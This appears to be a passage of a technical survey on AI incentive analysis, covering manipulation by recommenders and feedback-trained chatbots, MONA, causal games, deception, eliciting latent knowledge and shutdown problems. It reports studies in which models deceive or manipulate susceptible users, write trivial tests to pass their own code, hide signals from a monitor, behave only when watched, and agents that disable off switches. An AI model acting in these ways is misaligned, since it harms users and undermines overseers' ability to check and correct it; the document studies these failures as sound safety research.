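Krueger and colleagues showed that keeping a system short-sighted does not always stop it from changing its users, even though a short-sighted system has no incentive to change them for later gain. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning to predict its readers, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

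In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour given unlimited training, and hidden if it would not. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

They built tiny environments to test for this. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point on the next step. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect. Simple learners with a discount factor of 0 almost always did.

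Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher and so were more likely to be copied. Large populations often learned to cooperate.

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though no outer process was selecting among learners. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to receive the benefit of past cooperation while it is cooperating again, so the algorithm wrongly credits the present move for that benefit.

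Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most settings. With ten learners and very frequent copying, cooperation still sometimes reached 20%.

They also simulated a news recommender in which people grow more interested in whatever they see, and return more often if they like it. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the recommenders' accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so tests on a weaker system would have missed it. Context swapping did not solve the problem here.

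Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a good service may fairly win loyal readers. The training process scored recommenders as if readers' interests had followed a baseline, then used those scores to select which recommenders to copy. Averaged over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in interests, had little effect on accuracy or loyalty, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

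None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, and an accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. The simulation isn't stable in the sense that path-specific objectives require, and the remaining drift is a by-product that these objectives were never meant to prevent.

### Language models trained on user feedback

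The same issue arises when developers train chatbots on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the chatbot. The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

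Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

These cases differ in causal structure. A user who already wants approval for taking drugs will reward a chatbot that gives it, so the chatbot doesn't have to change the user. In the conversations about risky choices, the user was undecided. The simulation assumed that a user who went ahead would enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The user's behaviour lies on the path from the chatbot's advice to its reward, so influencing that behaviour is a means to the reward. Williams and colleagues say this set-up doesn't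 realistically describe all users, but think a chatbot could learn to identify the minority it does describe.

They tested that idea in the therapy-like conversations by making only some users susceptible. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An impact measure that averages over all users would barely register this, and a developer reading a random sample of conversations could easily miss it.

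The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were of limited use. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was. Filtering out problematic conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers did not test a path-specific objective. For a chatbot, that would mean estimating how users would have rated a reply if it had not influenced them, even though the reply is what they are rating.

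### Cutting the path through time

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, avoids the need to name delicate variables. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its present step. Such an agent would neglect anything that pays off later, so an overseer adds approval for actions that look useful for the future. At each step the agent maximises

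$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that MONA narrows an agent's incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, it can have one only on the present state, reward and approval. The agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick that would increase its reward at a later step, even if the overseer couldn't detect the trick. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step.

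Two of the MONA experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward went up, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code could not influence how the model wrote its tests. As a result, the model earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

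In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

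Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed each application, and the result served as the approval for the rewritten text. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, because basing approval on outcomes had restored the link between outcomes and reward that MONA was meant to remove.

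In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined where approval should come from. The study used the third environment from the MONA paper, a gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original results, which Heath checked, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of episodes and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with perfect approval led to the trick in no episodes and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

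Heath replaced the perfect approval with models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to good behaviour or to the trick. The best of these agents never used the trick, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has had little chance to discover the trick, so this result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe with full training.

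MONA also makes agents somewhat less capable, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that looks like a mistake, such as the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues presented the method as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat. A model can write code that returns the answers its tests expect, and the robot in the vase room can collect its 10 points by touching the sensor cable on its first move. The proof also assumes that the agent optimises one step at a time. Krueger and colleagues' learners were meant to do that too, but copying the most successful ones restored the incentive to look beyond the current step. Choosing among several MONA agents by their total reward could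 do the same.

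## Several decisions and several agents, from 2021

MONA simplifies matters by making an agent optimise one step at a time, but when an agent plans ahead, its reasons for acting now depend on what it will do later. The graphical tests that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021 assume a single decision, so researchers had to define incentives for an agent that makes several decisions, and then for several agents that respond to one another.

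### A lock with two digits

Carey illustrates the difficulty with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent sets one digit, then the other, and earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens. If it begins with 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because setting that digit to 9 is a means of earning the reward. If it begins with 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so it has no such incentive. Likewise, an agent that will set the second digit to 3 has no incentive to control the first.

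Carey's solution is to examine one decision at a time, holding fixed the rules the agent follows for its other decisions. An incentive can then hold in four senses, each of which implies the next:

- under every policy, good or bad
- under every optimal policy
- under some optimal policy
- under at least one policy, good or bad

Every optimal policy for the lock begins with 9, so the incentive on the second digit holds under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. If the agent could earn the same reward by using a key instead of setting the first digit, using the key would also be optimal and would make the second digit irrelevant. The incentive would then hold under only some optimal policies.

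The distinction matters for testing because an agent that enters 8 early in training has no incentive on the second digit, but acquires one as soon as training corrects the 8.

The single-decision tests can still rule out incentives. The designer treats all but one of the agent's decisions as chance events and applies the single-decision criterion to the remaining one. If the criterion rules out an incentive, there is none in any of the four senses. Otherwise, some policy in some model with that graph has the incentive, but it may be a poor policy that no trained agent would follow.

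### What a forgetful agent needs to see

Proving that a test is complete is harder with several decisions. The single-decision proof for value of information builds a model in which the agent needs a particular observation, such as a coin toss that its decision has to match. This construction can fail with two decisions. If the agent can see the toss at both decisions and only the later one has to match it, the agent can ignore the toss at the first decision and observe it at the second.

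Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, solved this by adding a task in which the later decision has to convey the earlier one. The task adds two hidden coins, left and right. The agent's first decision determines which of them it sees. It then has to name one of the two and report how it landed. It earns 1 if its report is correct, and another 1 if it named the coin that matches the original toss (say, left for heads and right for tails).

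An agent that sees the original toss from the start uncovers the matching coin and earns 2. An agent that sees the toss only later uncovers the wrong coin half the time and then has to guess, so it averages at most 1.75. Seeing the toss early is therefore worth 0.25. Van Merwijk and colleagues extended this construction to any number of decisions, solving each model backwards from the last decision.

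Their result covers soluble diagrams. In plain words, a diagram is soluble if one can order the decisions so that the agent can always choose its best rule for the next decision without knowing which rules it followed before. Formally, for each decision $D_i$,

$$\Pi_{<i}\;\perp\;U(D_i)\;\mid\;\mathrm{Fa}(D_i).$$

Here $\Pi_{<i}$ stands for the rules behind earlier decisions, $U(D_i)$ for the utilities that $D_i$ can affect, $\mathrm{Fa}(D_i)$ for the decision together with what the agent observes when making it, and $\perp$ for d-separation. An agent always satisfies this condition if it forgets nothing, or forgets only things that are irrelevant to what it can still affect.

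As in the single-decision case, the method is to delete useless information links. With several decisions, deleting one link can make another useless, so the process repeats, in any order, until no useless links remain. An observation of a chance variable can have value of information exactly when its link survives. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the deleted links are worthless, and van Merwijk and colleagues proved that every surviving link is valuable in some model.

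The criterion doesn't work for memories of the agent's own decisions. In the lock example, the test would keep a link from the first digit to the second decision, but an agent that plans to enter 9 twice doesn't need to remember entering the first 9.

Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the criterion to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a person. The links from the suggestions remain under the criterion, which supports an earlier informal claim that such a system can learn about its reward from the person's orders. They also added the criterion to PyCID.

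In insoluble diagrams, remembering a decision can be valuable. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss, makes a decision, forgets the toss and then has to call it. If it remembers the decision, it can use it to record the result, for example by raising its left hand for heads, and call the toss correctly every time instead of half the time. To interpret the decision later, the agent has to know which rule it followed, and this makes the diagram insoluble.

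Lee and Bareinboim (2020) published the strongest test for such diagrams, a set of conditions that together prove an observation worthless. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) proved that one of these conditions is necessary. If it fails throughout a diagram that also passes the basic single-decision checks, any observation in that diagram is valuable in some model.

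Carey and colleagues could not prove the same for the remaining conditions, because an agent can use some decisions to pass information to others in so many ways. In one diagram, it can spread information over two other decisions and recover it by comparing them, so it loses nothing when the direct observation is removed. They could sometimes block such routes by adding noise, but not in this diagram, and they left a complete criterion as an open problem.

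Long chains of decisions are also easier to handle in pieces. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adapts the single-agent models so that researchers can build components separately and join them at shared variables. A component can leave an input open, with no probabilities attached, until another component supplies it. In the opening example, a consumer spreads spending over two periods, and savings are the only link between them. The best choice in the final period is to spend everything, so one can solve that period first and then work out how much to save.

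A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time, with a discount factor that may vary. It can also include how memories form, so what an agent remembers is part of the problem instead of a fixed assumption. The framework covers only one agent so far.

### Agents that respond to each other

In the early 2000s, Koller and Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues gave the arrows in these diagrams a causal meaning and called the result a causal game.

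In a game, the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others, so there is usually no single optimal policy to analyse. Instead, one can analyse a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, so a question about it can have several answers. The single-agent definitions depend on whether something holds under every optimal policy, and for a game one can check whether it holds in every equilibrium.

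Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker and a firm. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and the firm's hiring system observes only whether a worker went to university. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

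Suppose someone sends a worker to university without the firm's knowledge. In some equilibria the firm hires graduates, so the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In others, nobody chooses university and the firm would reject any graduate, so the worker's expected payoff is −1.5.

Now suppose the government announces that a lottery will send half of all workers to university. A degree is no longer evidence of a worker's character, and the firm, knowing this, does best to hire everyone. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

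Both interventions change who goes to university, but the firm can adapt only to the lottery. Causal games represent this difference by adding a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows from whatever that rule depends on. Intervening on the worker's rule can change the firm's rule, but intervening on the worker's decision does not. A model that treated the firm as a fixed part of the environment would leave out the firm's response.

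Some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a warehouse robot fills orders either quickly or slowly, and sometimes breaks things when it moves quickly. A second robot sees the first one's speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages, though patrolling can get in the way. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the order robot's first.

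| | Patrol | No patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one equilibrium, the order robot moves fast and the patrol robot patrols whatever the order robot does. But if the order robot did slow down, the patrol robot would get 5 by patrolling when it could get 6. Requiring an equilibrium in every subgame (a part of the game that can be solved independently) excludes such threats. The patrol robot then patrols only if the order robot moves fast. The order robot may still move fast, so the behaviour can look the same as before, but the prediction of what would happen if it slowed down is different, and a designer considering a speed limit needs that prediction.

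Subgames also make large games quicker to solve, and a diagram often reveals more of them than the usual game tree does. If the firm cared only about workers' education and not their character, the diagram would show that its hiring decision is a subgame that can be solved separately. The tree would miss this subgame because it still distinguishes hard workers from lazy ones.

Forgetting causes more trouble in games than for a single agent, because the game may have no equilibrium. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give the example of Bob, who plays a coin-matching game against Alice. He has to submit heads or tails in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. He loses if the two choices differ. If he always picks the same side, Alice can exploit it, but if he chooses at random each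 time, his choices often differ, so no pair of policies is stable. An equilibrium does exist if Bob can toss a coin once before the game and use the result for both choices.

Fox and colleagues distinguish this forgetfulness from absent-mindedness, in which an agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. In a well-known puzzle, a driver earns 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for the second and 1 for neither, but cannot tell which exit is coming up and so has to follow the same rule at both. The best rule is to drive on with probability 2/3, which earns 4/3 on average, a third of the 4 that a driver with a working memory would get. The analysis also applies to AI agents whose policies use no memory, and to teams whose members cannot share everything they know.

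### A definition of deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues used causal games to define deception. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false statement that it does not itself believe. Intent has the causal meaning described earlier. The paper defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would act differently after observing that the statement was false.

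Suppose an AI system selling a used car tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident, when it has. If the system relied on records that are wrong, it has made a mistake. If its reward doesn't depend on what the buyer does, the buyer's false belief is a by-product. The system deceives the buyer only if it doesn't believe the claim and makes it in order to influence the purchase.

Other definitions have fewer conditions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, regardless of what the deceiver believes. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on research on animal signaling. These definitions are easier to apply to systems whose beliefs are hard to establish, but they don't distinguish a lie from a useful error.

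Because the causal definition requires intent, a diagram can sometimes rule deception out. Deception requires a directed path from the deceiver's decision, through the target's decision, to the deceiver's utility, and the target must be unable to observe the fact in question. As with the other graphical criteria, a diagram that meets these conditions shows only that deception is possible.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turned the definition of deception into a program that goes through every setting of a small game and checks each condition. The study compared two remedies in two games. One was a path-specific objective, which removes the agent's reason to influence the target. The other was shielding, which checks a policy for deception and replaces it with a safe one if it finds any.

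In one game, an agent with no remedy learned to deceive, while agents with either remedy learned the best honest policy. In the other game, the agent could earn reward only by influencing the target. The agent with shielding still learned the best honest policy, but the agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing, because the objective removed its incentive to persuade the target honestly along with its incentive to deceive.

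### Questions whose answers nobody can check

The deception check works because the game is small and fully specified, so the truth of any statement can be checked. Developers often can't check what an AI system tells them, and that is when they most want an honest answer. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe.

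In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to state the problem of getting an agent to report what it knows. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. The developers can reward only what they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from a hidden fact to the reward.

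Their first result is that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers.

Problems arise on questions that the evaluator gets wrong. Suppose an AI system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct, and all the training examples are easy enough for the engineer to label correctly. One possible agent reports whether the code is correct, and another reports what the engineer would say. Both get full marks in training, but they disagree about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator.

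They prove two theorems about this for what they call robustly capable agents, which choose an optimal policy however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would lose reward. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, as long as it doesn't favor some agents over others among those that are robustly capable under the training conditions. Adding harder questions to the training data can therefore backfire. If the engineer mislabels them in a predictable way, the simulator goes from a possible result to the only one that earns full reward.

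The proofs assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it directly observes. Christiano and colleagues were also concerned about systems whose concepts don't match ours, for which it is unclear what an honest answer would be. The theorem about mistaken evaluators also requires that an answer affect nothing except the reward, which excludes forecasts that people act on.

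"Impossibility" in the title is a strong word for the second theorem, which shows that a certain kind of training cannot guarantee honesty but gives no probability that the result will be dishonest. The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference: if two agents do equally well, training may produce either, including the unwanted one. Actual training methods are probably not indifferent, since they tend to find some solutions more readily than others that score the same.

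In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues extend the conclusion to any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. However, the theorem would not apply to such a strategy if it happened to favour honest agents consistently. The theorem also does not apply to training that selects agents by their internal workings, and they suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback of that kind.

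## Incentives around shutdown and correction, from 2015 to shutdown games

If training can't guarantee that a system answers honestly, its developers need to be able to stop it when they notice a problem, but the system's objective may give it a reason to prevent them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and studied a shutdown button as the simplest case. They looked for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses the button, but gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to pass this behaviour on to any systems it builds, and to do its normal task unless the button is pressed.

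### A reward for shutting down

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if they don't press the button, and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if they do.

Suppose normal operation gives the agent a utility of 10, a button press gives it $c$, and the programmers will press the button with probability ½. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of $5 + c/2$. If tampering reduces utility by 1, the agent can disable the button and be sure of 9, or trick the programmers into pressing it and be sure of $c - 1$. It disables the button if $c$ is below 8 and causes a press if $c$ is above 12. If tampering reduces utility by only 0.1, the range in which the agent leaves the button alone shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. The range also depends on the utility of normal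 operation. If that rises from 10 to 30 and tampering reduces utility by 1, an agent with $c = 10$ gets 29 by disabling the button and expects only 20 from leaving it alone.

If the reward for shutdown is too high, an agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, and that an agent that wants to shut down has the advantage that it will switch itself off instead of harming anyone if it escapes human control. But *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent may switch itself off before doing any work.

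### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues examined a version that replaces the fixed reward with compensation that depends on the agent's first action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

Here $U_N$ is the normal utility and $U_S$ is a utility that favours shutdown. After a press, the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$. Its expected utility is therefore $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$ whether or not the press occurs, so it has no incentive to change the probability of a press. After the press, $f(a)$ is fixed, so the agent can increase its utility only through $U_S$, which it maximises by shutting down.

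The same equation makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Say a careful version, which halts the machines after a press, is worth 9.99 in normal operation. A careless version is worth 10 but lets the machines run on after a press, which $U_S$ scores as −1,000 instead of 0. If the programmers press the button, the careless agent receives

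$$-1000 + \big(10 - (-1000)\big) = 10,$$

and the careful agent receives 9.99. The compensation refunds the whole loss, so the agent saves itself the 0.01 and writes the careless version.

Indifference can also give an agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility given no press, which sets the compensation for a press, then rises to 10. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

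Taylor's 2016 variant, causal indifference, fixes both faults. The agent plans for two worlds, one in which someone sets the instruction to "continue" and one in which someone sets it to "shut down", and its actions can't change the weight each world gets. The careless software now loses 1,000 in the second world, and the arm gains nothing because the coin is fair in both. This is a path-specific objective that leaves out the agent's influence on the instruction. It still gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know to give the right instruction.

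### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would have an incentive to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

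Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the action's value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone instead of acting at once. As with the umbrella forecast, the person's decision has value because it can change whether the robot acts.

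In general, the incentive to leave the switch alone is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $U$ is the action's value to the person and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

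People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which falls to 2 when $e = 0.4$. Beyond that point, the robot does better by disabling the switch. More generally, let $p$ be the robot's probability that the action is good, with $p$ above ½. Waiting is worth $10(p - e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$, so waiting is better only if

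$$e < 1 - p.$$

The robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure will override a person who errs 2% of the time, and one that is completely sure will override anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more realistic model, where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proved that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

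A robot is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it very unsure of itself, because it then does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. The off-switch game also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide what to do.

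A more basic objection is that the robot must already be trying to maximise the person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had described an agent that aims for people's internal satisfaction but is unsure whether opiates or stimulants provide more of it. It would study the question but resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. By its measure, whoever intervenes is making a mistake, so $e$ is large and it has no reason to defer.

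### The same reward, different training rules

These analyses assume an agent that maximises its objective exactly. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt found that when a supervisor sometimes replaces an agent's chosen action with another, what the agent learns depends on the training rule.

Q-learning ignores interruptions, so it learns the policy that would be best with no supervisor. Sarsa has two natural versions. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, so a route on which the supervisor intervenes looks worse, and the agent learns to avoid it. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy and ends up like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more. Anything that affects the reward, including the supervisor, therefore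 affects the policy it learns.

They compared all four in a small test of oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The table shows the behaviour the agents learned, along with results from two gridworlds.

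| Training rule | Oversight test | Reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Tries to exploit the real task and gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Exploits the simulation, where nobody checks | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves in the simulation, then exploits the real task | 3 | Yes | No |

The evolution strategy learned to deceive its supervisor. Q-learning kept getting caught because it attributed the loss from an aborted task to the supervisor's decision to abort, so it never learned to value exploiting the flaw less. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that get caught arguably the best, since getting caught reveals that the reward is flawed.

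The whisky test shows a drawback of ignoring interventions. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent's later actions mostly random. An agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores this randomness, so it drinks. A designer can avoid the problem by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and the supervisor's interventions as changes to the agent's actions, but has to know in advance which is which.

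### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used a causal influence diagram to work out what people need from an agent they might want to stop. Its central path is

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

The agent first does something that may affect the person ($D_1$), then the person asks it to stop or lets it continue ($H$), and then the agent decides how to respond ($D_2$). $S$ is whether the agent and any other agents it has created shut down, and $U$ is the person's utility, with 0 as the neutral level. Keeping $D_2$ and $S$ separate allows for an agent that tries to obey but has already created others that keep running.

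Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might persuade a user not to leave, or open a new window when the user does. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- Obedience means that if someone requests shutdown, the agent and everything it has created shut down. In symbols, $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$, where 0 stands for shutdown.
- Vigilance means that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the agent continued.
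- Caution means that shutting down would do no harm on average, or $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

If an agent is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant, that person is on average no worse off than the neutral level of 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and because the agent is cautious, always stopping would give an average outcome of 0 or more.

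Dropping any condition leaves a loophole. Without vigilance, the chatbot could obey any request to stop but ensure that nobody makes one. Without caution, an agent that runs a power grid could make its own shutdown cause a blackout, which would give a vigilant person good reason not to request it.

Obedience and vigilance also keep people in control if their values change. Carey and Everitt contrast this with a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, because it has worked out what the user really wants. The chatbot may serve that user well, but it would fail someone who wanted it to obey.

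The conditions don't exclude all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, provided that they were better off overall.

Carey and Everitt then asked which methods produce agents that meet the conditions. The off-switch game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a person's values while acting on them.

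| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | All three conditions, but obedience only in situations that actually arise | An indifferent agent keeps the person vigilant and stays able to shut down; shutdown is always harmless |
| Causal indifference | All three conditions | An indifferent agent keeps the person vigilant and is cautious; obedience is possible |
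| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shuts down when it should, but may not obey | The agent learns the person's values exactly; the person never asks needlessly |
| Maximising reward subject to the three conditions | All three conditions | Someone can state the conditions precisely |

The assumption that indifference keeps people vigilant can fail. In one counterexample, the person wants shutdown half the time, and a manipulated person may fail to ask for it. If manipulation happens to earn more task reward, agents with either kind of indifference will manipulate, because indifference to the instruction does not discourage manipulation that is a by-product of the task. Utility indifference then leaves the person with an expected utility of −¼, which is worse than shutting down.

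The last method works almost by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility. If designers could write that down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to help people stay vigilant, and penalising side effects to encourage caution.

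*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on an explicit measure of human utility. It proposes learning several values separately instead of combining them into one reward, so that obeying the off switch can take priority over the task. It proves that if the learning errors are small, the probability that the agent violates any of the safety conditions is limited, even if the agent creates other agents.

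### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

Elliott Thornley attributes the shutdown problem to agents that rank every outcome against every other. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem Thornley published in 2024 about an agent that can raise or lower the chance that a button is pressed. Under six assumptions, the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without one, and cause the press if it prefers what would happen afterwards. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

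Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers three coins to two in a five-step run, but has no preference between a five-step run and a ten-step run. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the ten-step run if one coin were added to it, while this agent still wouldn't.

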